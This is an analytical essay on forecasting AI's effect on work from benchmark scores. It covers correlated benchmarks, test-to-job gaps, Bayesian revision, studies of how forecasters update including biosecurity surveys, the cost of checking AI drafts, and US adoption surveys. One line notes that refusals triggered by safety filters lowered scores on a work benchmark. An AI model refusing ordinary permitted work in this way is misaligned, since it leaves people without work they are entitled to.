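Developers usually announce several scores at once, and a forecaster who updates on each one separately counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows this using scores on twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, four of them meant to represent paid work, including its version of GDPval. Across the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate group.

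Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar conclusion with 39 benchmarks. Such correlations arise partly because newer models tend to do better on everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained half of the variation in the main dimension.

The work benchmarks aren't entirely redundant. Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. Summarising those eleven scores with three numbers instead of one gave slightly better predictions for the work benchmarks. This advantage held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The advantage also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the work benchmarks measure a special ability.

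Additional benchmarks narrow the forecaster's interval much less if the gaps between test and job are correlated. Suppose four benchmarks all show 60%, each with the same expected gap of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.7. If the gaps are independent, her estimate rises to 46% and her 80% interval narrows to 36–57%. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.8, she gets 45% and an interval of 30–61%, almost the same as with one benchmark. The 0.8 is a guess, because Zhu's correlations are between scores, not between gaps, and scores also rise together when models improve. But models that have practised on tests, and tests with complete instructions, would push several gaps in the same direction, so treating the gaps as independent is hard to defend.

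### How tests can understate ability

A test may also understate how well a system would perform at work. The AI systems in the maintainers' study had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, which a human programmer normally can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the systems can do.

Tools and spending also affect scores. In the GDPval experiment where better prompting raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points (about 0.2 in log-odds), Patwardhan and colleagues also had the model produce four versions and a GPT-5 judge pick one. Giving GPT-5 and o3 more reasoning effort raised their scores too. Some tests reject good work, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Refusals also lower scores, as those triggered by safety filters did on GDPx.

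Whether to correct for these depends on the question. A forecaster asking what AI could do for a firm that invests in good tools should expect a smaller or even negative gap.

She can build up her gap from separate guesses. In this illustration, positive numbers mean that the test flatters the system:

| Source of the gap | Expected size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | +0.1 | 0.2 |
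| Tuning to the test | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Selective publication | +0.1 | 0.15 |
| Complete instructions | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor tools, refusals and low spending | −0.4 | 0.35 |
| Total | +0.5 | 0.7 |

The sizes add up directly. If the guesses are independent, their variances also add up, and the square root of the sum is 0.69, or about 0.7. This total leaves a 24% chance that the test understates the system's ability. It also shows her where to look first, because complete instructions account for more than half of the variance. (Graders' mistakes, which pull win rates towards 50%, would need another row.)

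### Writing down the revision beforehand

After a striking result, it's easy to pick a gap that justifies whatever one already believes. An enthusiast can decide that the test was unusually realistic, and a sceptic can decide that the model had memorised it. The forecaster can guard against this by writing down what each possible score would do to her estimate before she sees any. With the prior and gap from the example, her plan is:

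| Test score | Estimate for ordinary work |
|---|---|
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 69% |

A score of 52% would leave her forecast at 40%, so she has committed to lowering it slightly if the score is 50%. The plan should also cover the case where nobody reports a score, because a developer's silence can be evidence. If she thinks developers publish 90% of the scores of systems that can do the job and 50% of the scores of systems that can't, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which lowers a 40% chance to 12%.

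For a yes-or-no question, she writes down a pair of conditional forecasts: one probability if the result occurs and one if it doesn't. The two have to average out to her current probability, weighted by how likely each branch is:

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

Here *p* is her current probability, *q* is the chance of the result, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are her probabilities with and without it. Suppose she is at 40%, would go to 50% after a score above 70%, and plans to stay at 40% otherwise. That is inconsistent unless she thinks such a score is impossible. If she gives it a 30% chance, she has to drop to 36% when it doesn't happen. People easily forget this downward update because the lack of a high score is rarely announced.

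She can still depart from the plan if she learns something it didn't cover, such as that an audit found half the tasks faulty. She should record why, so she can check later whether her exceptions improved her forecasts.

### Which result would tell her most

A result is worth waiting for if it would change her mind a lot and has a fair chance of happening. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, combine the two in a measure called the value of information:

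VOI = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is given by *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). It is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% and 100%. The value of information is therefore how much uncertainty she expects the result to remove.

Suppose her question is whether AI will succeed in most of a design firm's ordinary projects next year, and she gives it 40%. She compares three possible results:

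| Possible result | Chance | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Likelihood ratio of a yes | VOI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model gains 5 points on a familiar benchmark | 50% | 45% | 35% | 1.2 | 0.008 |
| Clients accept most of the AI's work in a blind trial | 30% | 75% | 25% | 4.5 | 0.160 |
| A large rival firm replaces all its designers with AI | 2% | 95% | 39% | 28.5 | 0.020 |

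The rival's decision has by far the highest likelihood ratio and would change her forecast the most, but it almost certainly won't happen. The client trial is worth eight times as much to her, partly because a no would also change her forecast a lot.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this method on a much larger question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about which events would most change their estimates of that chance, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their own forecasts of extinction would be if it did or did not happen. Among questions due to settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

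That is encouraging for the method, but only eight people took part. They were predicting how they would change their own minds, often working very quickly and with tiny probabilities. The events also provide little evidence about professional work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the resulting pairs.

Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models can find informative questions, using prices on the prediction market Polymarket rather than people's guesses. Eight models each proposed one intermediate question for each of 293 markets, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the weaker ones were indistinguishable from it. Markets may have anticipated some of the answers, which would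 shrink the price changes, but the result suggests that questions that sound relevant can be of little use.

A study of the gap would help the forecaster with the 60% test score more than another benchmark would. Suppose researchers gave the same system both the test and a sample of ordinary assignments, and the results reduced her standard deviation for the gap from 0.7 to 0.3. If the expected gap stayed at 0.5, her 80% interval would narrow from 29–61% to 38–56%. Three more benchmarks with strongly correlated gaps would narrow it only to 30–61%.

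## How forecasters have revised their estimates after benchmark results

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how people changed their forecasts in the tournament that gave superforecasters their name. The study covered 515 of the participants, who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They worked alone and could change a probability at any time until the question closed.

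### Small changes and good first guesses

Atanasov and colleagues recorded how often each person changed a forecast and by how much. Someone who moves from 25% to 45% and later to 9% makes changes of 20 and 36 percentage points, or 28 on average. They separately counted how often someone re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that one lucky streak couldn't affect both.

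The table shows the Brier scores that their statistical model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in everything except one habit. With no unusual habits, she would score 0.36. (These scores sum over both outcomes, so always answering 50% would earn 0.5.)

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1, scoring 0.39 | 2.8, scoring 0.33 |
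| Average size of a change | 10 points, scoring 0.33 | 31 points, scoring 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts re-entered unchanged | 1%, scoring 0.35 | 37%, scoring 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters therefore revised their estimates more often and by smaller amounts. People who were already superforecasters and worked in teams made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points on average. The main group made 2.0 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by an average of 20 points.

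This doesn't mean that forecasters should revise less. People who made small changes were already more accurate on their first attempt, so they had less to correct. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at first, but improved as the question went on. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the scores up to 4% worse, while changes 20–30% larger made them 0.3% better. About 65% of the participants would have gained from larger changes and 25% from smaller ones.

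By another measure, though, the participants' forecasts moved back and forth too much, and only people who made small changes avoided this. The same person can overreact to minor news and still revise their forecast less than the overall evidence warrants.

The organisers had randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained participants made 12% smaller revisions, although nobody had told them to. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. That estimate depends on further assumptions because the size of the revisions wasn't randomly assigned.

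Forecasters may also need to revise their estimates more after news about AI than after geopolitical news. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where information arrives in a few large steps. Benchmark results often arrive that way, as the RLI's did in July 2026.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

An experiment with cards can show exactly how far someone should revise an estimate. A forecasting tournament can't, because nobody knows the correct probability of a geopolitical event. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people online that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Participants saw one card from it and gave the probability of each deck. If diamonds made up 60% of the green deck and 40%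 of the purple one, for example, seeing a diamond made the green deck 60% likely.

The researchers varied the decks so that the right answer ranged from barely above 50% to about 95%. When it was below 64%, participants moved too far on average, and when it was above 64%, they didn't move far enough. The switch comes at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, participants responded roughly as if it were

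0.88 × *S*^0.76

In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, a card that should have moved participants' estimates from 50% to 52.5% moved them to about 54%, and one that should have moved them to 90% moved them to only 83%. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they guess that its strength is closer to average.

Suppose the formula also held for the forecaster who gave AI a 40% chance of succeeding at most of a design firm's projects. After the five-point gain on a familiar benchmark, she would raise her estimate to between 46% and 47%, when she should have raised it to 45%. After the successful client trial, her estimate would be 69%, when it should have been 75%.

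The error on weak evidence looks harmless, but there is far more weak evidence about AI than strong. Five separate results with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each should raise 40% to 52%. Someone who followed the formula each time would reach 58%. (Participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, so people may not exaggerate in this way when a developer publishes several scores together.)

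When participants had to pay to see cards, they also bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence. A forecaster with the same habit would read every leaderboard update but skip the rare study of ordinary work. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, which suggests that skilled forecasters are less prone to these errors.

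Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They compared the movement in the implied probabilities with the amount of uncertainty the news removed. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Option prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect measure of belief. But if the pattern holds for AI, forecasters are most likely to overreact to a new score when their question concerns the 2030s or 2040s.

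### What LEAP's panelists changed

In LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists for a second time to forecast the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and FRI calculated that person's average.

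| People who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so the small average change hides some large moves in both directions. Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved about twice as far, and the gap between the two groups halved. Superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome was level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The share of experts choosing level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

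The two answers came nine months apart, with new products, scores and news in between, so the change can't be attributed to any one benchmark. FRI also asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI defines this as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI's post gives no previous answers to that question, so these dates don't show whether forecasters revised their estimates.

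Another question came closer to testing how panelists respond to a single result. FRI asked them to forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach on METR's test by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

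FRI's post doesn't report whether people who answered after 8 May gave higher numbers, though they should have. The question is about a record, which can't fall unless METR corrects a score, so the public's median was already too low, and anyone who knew the new result and still answered 3.4 hours expected a further gain of only 10% in nearly eight months. The experts' original median implied a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the new record would grow to about 6.6 hours by the end of December. A panelist who thought Mythos had merely come early could reasonably answer less than 6.6 hours, but an answer as low as 3.4 would be hard to defend.

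A revision to the 2026 forecast needn't carry over in full to later years. The experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach 8 hours around September 2027. So the experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, and one early result is only weak evidence of whether it will.

### A virology test that AI had already passed

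A 2025 survey on biological risk produced a much larger surprise. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated it assuming AI had gained particular abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

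The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match them only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, then compared AI models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

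An expert who gave exactly those two numbers, and who accepted that o3 had met the condition, should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%. FRI's summary doesn't say what respondents did when told. The numbers do fit their belief that the achievement was years away. If someone gives a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% after the achievement, she can't think the achievement more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. (This is a rough check, since the two medians may come from different people.)

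An expert might have had reason to revise her estimate only part of the way. When she imagined AI matching the virologists, she may have pictured a system from the 2030s that was also better at planning, finding materials and guiding a novice through hands-on work. o3 passed the test years earlier, perhaps without those abilities, which would make its result less alarming than the condition she had in mind.

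She might also expect safeguards. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' restrictions and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. But the test result alone gave her no reason to think anyone had adopted these measures.

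### What forecasters did when told a trial's result

A later FRI survey does show how people responded to new results, though these came from a laboratory trial and not a benchmark. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025.

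The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models would finish all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, apparently five people and four. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 (40%) lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These counts don't support the claim in the post's summary that most forecasters revised down slightly.

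Parry and colleagues counted separately the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best. Six of them (40%) lowered their risk estimate, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). One would expect the people most surprised by the result to have revised more often, so something besides surprise seems to have driven many of the revisions, though the numbers are small and even the best forecasters may have been somewhat surprised. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and three months of other news had passed.

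The forecasters revised their estimates much more on questions closer to the trial than on the risk of a large outbreak, which makes sense because an outbreak depends on much besides whether a novice can complete three tasks. In 2025, the median respondent expected 27% of novices with language models to succeed. The new median prediction was only 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. Half of the new answers lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is remarkably close agreement given that only about four novices with language models succeeded in the last trial. Some of that agreement probably comes from forecasters following each other.

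### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI forecasting tools, compares published forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts to later dates, as did Metaculus' forecasters and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved to earlier dates in early 2026. Everyone in the comparison who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

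FutureSearch attributes Kokotajlo and Lifland's latest forecast revision to rapid progress at Anthropic. That would make it a response to new data, but the post doesn't separate the effect of new results from the effect of changed assumptions about how to project them. The difference can be large, as an invented example shows.

In January 2026, a forecaster thinks that AI will automate most cognitive work when its time horizon reaches 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon is 4 hours and doubles every six months, so she expects it to reach 2,048 hours after nine doublings, in July 2030. In April, a new model reaches 8 hours, more than the 5.7 she expected. She then reconsiders the pace of doubling and the target as well.

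| Step | Projected date | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January estimate | July 2030 | |
| New score of 8 hours | April 2030 | 3 |
| Doubling time cut from 6 months to 5 | August 2029 | 8 |
| Target lowered from 2,048 hours to 512 | October 2028 | 10 |

Her date moves by 21 months, but only 3 of those come directly from the score. The new doubling time is also partly a response to data, since a surprising score is some evidence of a faster trend. The lower target is purely a change of assumption. The split also depends on the order in which she makes the changes. If she lowered the target first, it would account for 12 months and the faster pace for 6. Forecasters can avoid confusion by publishing both their new date and the date their old model gives with the new scores.

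The agreement in early 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks. The post includes only people who had published at least two fairly precise forecasts, and some of their definitions fit the comparison only loosely. Several presumably read each other's work. If they all reacted to the same few Anthropic models, their revisions are closer to one observation than to a dozen.

### When it is reasonable not to revise

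People who see the same score can disagree about how well it represents ordinary work. In the earlier example, estimates based on a 60% test score ranged from 36% to 68%, depending on the assumed gap. People may also have expected different scores, which affects how far they can raise their estimates. Suppose two forecasters both give AI a 40% chance of doing a job before a score comes out. The one who gave that score a 90% chance can raise her estimate to at most 0.4/0.9, or 44%, while the one who gave it a 50% chance could go as high as 80%.

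A forecaster can therefore reasonably leave her estimate unchanged after an impressive result if she was nearly certain of the result beforehand, if the score doesn't separate systems that can do the job from systems that can't, or if she doubts the measurement, as METR doubted its own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 30 people who didn't change their estimates of outbreak risk after the laboratory trial may have had reasons like these, or they may not have thought about it for long, and we can't tell which from their estimates.

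When a question has a deadline, a forecaster who keeps the same number as time passes has changed her view. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some threshold within twelve months, and assumes the chance is the same each month until it does. That is about 4.2% a month. If four months go by without it happening, her forecast should fall to 29%. If she still answers 40%, she has raised her monthly estimate to 6.2%, perhaps without noticing.

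This also explains why several revisions in the same direction needn't be a mistake. FutureSearch's author notes that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her forecast will move next. Strictly, this is true only of the average change, which should be zero. The forecaster with the twelve-month question is 96% sure that her number will fall by about 2.6 points next month, but the 4% chance that it jumps to 100% exactly offsets the likely decline.

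## From benchmark scores to a forecast of adoption

If an AI system wins half of its comparisons with professionals, those professionals can't simply hand over half of their work, because somebody has to read every draft to find out which ones are good enough. Suppose a task takes a professional 7 hours and checking an AI's draft takes her 1 hour. She uses the draft if it passes and does the whole task herself if it doesn't. With *H* hours for the task, *R* hours for the check and a probability *p* that she accepts the draft, her expected time is

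*R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

If she accepts half of the drafts, she needs 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. She now tries AI on every task but still works 64% of the hours she did before. AI saves her time only if *p* is above *R*/*H*, which here is 1/7, or about 14%. At 10% acceptance she would need 7.3 hours, more than the 7 hours she needs without AI.

If a professional accepts AI drafts for half of her tasks, those tasks may account for much less than half of her hours, since AI win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. Suppose she has five 2-hour tasks and five 12-hour tasks, and accepts 70% of the drafts for the short tasks and 30% for the long ones. She has accepted half of the drafts, but they replace only 25 of her 70 hours.

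### GDPval's own estimates of time and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues apply the same model to GDPval's 220 public tasks. A professional needs 404 minutes per task on average, and the graders took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, so AI saves time only if it succeeds on more than 27% of tasks. The task costs $361 and the check $86, so AI breaks even on cost at a 24% success rate.

The table gives their estimates of speed relative to an unaided professional, where anything below 1 means that AI slows the work down.

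| Model | Win rate | No checking or redoing | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional, but when the professional has to check its output and redo the failures, the work goes only 12% faster than it would without GPT-5. The cost advantage also shrinks, from a factor of 474 to 1.18.

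In the last column, the professional asks for new drafts until one is good enough. If every attempt has the same chance of success, her expected time falls towards *R*/*p*, which is 2 hours in the 7-hour example. But attempts at the same task are rarely independent. If the AI can do half of her tasks and will never manage the other half, allowing a second attempt raises her time from 4.5 hours to 5, whereas with independent attempts it would fall to 3.25. Patwardhan and colleagues expect their formula to overestimate her time instead, because a professional learns to correct her request after a bad draft and gets quicker at checking.

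A firm's standard for accepting work matters more than either of these. The table counts only drafts that graders preferred to the professional's, but many firms would use slightly worse work. GPT-5 did not win in 61% of its comparisons, and experts who re-rated its losing work called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If that share holds, at most 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unusable. A firm that accepted the rest would spend about 185 minutes per task and work 2.2 times as fast as before.

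The inputs are rough too. The experts reported their own task times, which reviewers checked, and the graders compared at least two deliverables, so checking one might take less than 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time someone would spend checking a professional's work, but this matters little. If the professional's version also needs an hour's check, the break-even point in the 7-hour example falls only from 14% to 12.5%.

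### Costly errors, liability and missing context

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. At $60 an hour, the 2.5 hours saved in the 7-hour example are worth $150 per task. Suppose 3% of the failed drafts are catastrophic, as experts judged for GPT-5, and the professional overlooks one in ten of those. Then 0.15% of all tasks do serious damage, and the expected damage outweighs the saving if a mistake costs more than $100,000 on average. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, unlike a clumsy shop announcement. Professionals also make catastrophic mistakes, so a firm should count only the additional ones against AI, which GDPval doesn't measure.

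Liability affects adoption mostly by increasing the time people spend checking AI's work. An engineer who signs a drawing is responsible for it whoever drew it, so she may spend 3 hours on a check that a colleague with less liability would finish in one.

A test also supplies the context for a task. GDPval's graders rated 89% of its requests as well specified. At work, some details are in the professional's head or a colleague's inbox, and she has to write them down before the AI can start. The table adds this extra work to the 7-hour example, using invented figures.

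| Situation | Expected time at 50% acceptance | Acceptance needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| 1-hour check | 4.5 hours | 14% |
| 1-hour check, 1.5 hours to gather context | 6 hours | 36% |
| 3-hour check | 6.5 hours | 43% |
| 3-hour check, 1.5 hours to gather context | 8 hours | 64% |

(The model is harsh in one respect. If a failed draft still contains half of the work, the professional in the first row needs only 2.75 hours, and AI saves her time even if she never accepts a draft whole.)

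Suppose a quarter of all firms are in each of the four situations, and each firm adopts AI as soon as it saves time. When acceptance rises from 30% to 50%, the share of firms using AI jumps from 25% to 75%. A further rise to 60% changes nothing, and the remaining quarter adopt AI at 65%. Real firms differ in many more ways, which would smooth out these jumps, but each extra point on a benchmark still wouldn't raise adoption by a fixed amount.

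Economists rate occupations by "exposure", which is roughly how much of the work generative AI could help with. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that exposure explains only about half of the variation in how much workers use AI, and that some people use it for far more tasks than others who do similar work. Some users also misjudge whether AI helps them. In a METR trial, experienced programmers expected it to save them time, but they took longer with it.

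### What counts as adoption

A hypothetical town has nine shops with five staff each and a hospital with 455. Only the hospital uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it for 4 hours of their 40-hour week. The town's adoption rate could be reported as 10% (employers that use AI), 91% (workers whose employer uses it), 18% (workers who use it themselves) or 1.8% (work hours it assists).

The US Census Bureau measures the first with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and asks 200,000 of them every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running copy of the results, the share using AI was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

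The Census Bureau has changed the question twice (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. The broader wording almost doubled the reported share, so comparing figures from before and after that change would suggest a boom that didn't happen. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", with a new list of examples. The share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with that wording, but it had moved by more than that between earlier surveys, so the new name may have had no effect.

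Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares results from three surveys for the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

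Allen thinks the main reason is what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI the most. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted the Bureau's answers by employment, the 18% rose to only 32%, which leaves 46 points of the gap to the executives' 78% for other causes. Allen lists several possibilities. Census respondents may think the question means substantial use, about one in ten of them don't know whether their firm uses AI, and senior managers may feel pressure to say that it does.

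Survey results for small businesses depend just as much on who answers. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them said they used AI. In the Census survey, the figure for firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21% and 24%. Owners who seek out a business course are presumably keener on new tools than most. Even in the Goldman group, only 15% had fully built AI into their core operations.

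Adoption figures are lowest when they measure time. In a survey behind *Firm Data on AI*, 69% of firms used AI and more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. In the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.2% of work hours across all employed adults in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year before.

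| Measure (US) | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Kent Applied) | 25.0% | to 1 November 2026 |
| Same question, firms with 250 or more employees (Willison) | 40.7% | average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week (Dror Poleg's tracker) | nearly 40% | second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who use AI daily (Metaculus) | 15% | May 2026 |
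| Work hours that generative AI assists (Forecasting Research Institute) | 4.1% | November 2024 |
| Work hours that generative AI saves (FRED) | 2.2% | first quarter of 2026 |

The figure for assisted hours is two years old, and the share has risen since, according to the FRED Blog.

AI companies' revenue, which respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey misjudged, doesn't directly measure adoption. It includes licences that nobody uses and leaves out a bookkeeper who relies on a free version every day. If use doubles while prices halve, revenue stays the same. Revenue also includes sales to consumers and to other countries, so a forecaster can't convert it into a share of American work. Allen adds that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investments. Revenue could then rise sharply while most offices barely changed.

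### Earlier technologies and the pace so far

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because it can spread only as fast as organisations and institutions adapt to it, however quickly the models improve. Economists gave similar reasons in a survey on growth and jobs, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarised in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity rose. Others expected that human labour would remain the bottleneck in many sectors, and that power plants, data centres and chips would take years to build.

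Those decades are a base rate for productivity, and forecasters should be careful about using them to forecast adoption. The delay starts when a technology is already widespread. It is a reason to doubt that AI will soon transform GDP, but it doesn't imply that few firms will use AI in 2028.

One forecaster quoted by Metaculus offers a faster precedent for jobs. Employment of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, a loss of about 13% a year. The decline took five years even though the technology they worked with was nearly obsolete. This is a single, memorable case, so it probably overstates how fast occupations usually shrink.

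The same forecaster expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, as mobile phones spread faster than landlines. This is plausible because an office that already has computers can try a chat assistant without buying or wiring anything. The Census figures also show growth speeding up. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* reports that, under the oldest wording, the share of firms using AI rose by 1.2 percentage points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 a year afterwards. Poleg chose the date of the change from the data, which makes a break easier to find. With the second wording, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months.

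In log-odds, that last rise is 0.042 a month. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 0.20 a month in its first year, almost five times as fast. A forecaster who assumed that adoption by firms rises as fast as benchmark scores would therefore be far too high. If adoption continues at its own pace, it will rise from 25.0% to about 35% by November 2027. A straight-line projection gives 33%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. The pace matters more, since the log-odds forecast is 30% if the pace halves and 48% if it doubles.

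AI use can be widespread but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that the share of occupations where at least half do is only 40%. The share of tasks for which at least half of workers use AI is below 3%. Most of the remaining growth could therefore come from existing users doing more with AI, and counting the firms that use it would miss that growth.

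### Firms' plans for the next six months

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% said yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By 1 November, 25.0% of firms were using AI, at least 2 points above the share that had expected to.

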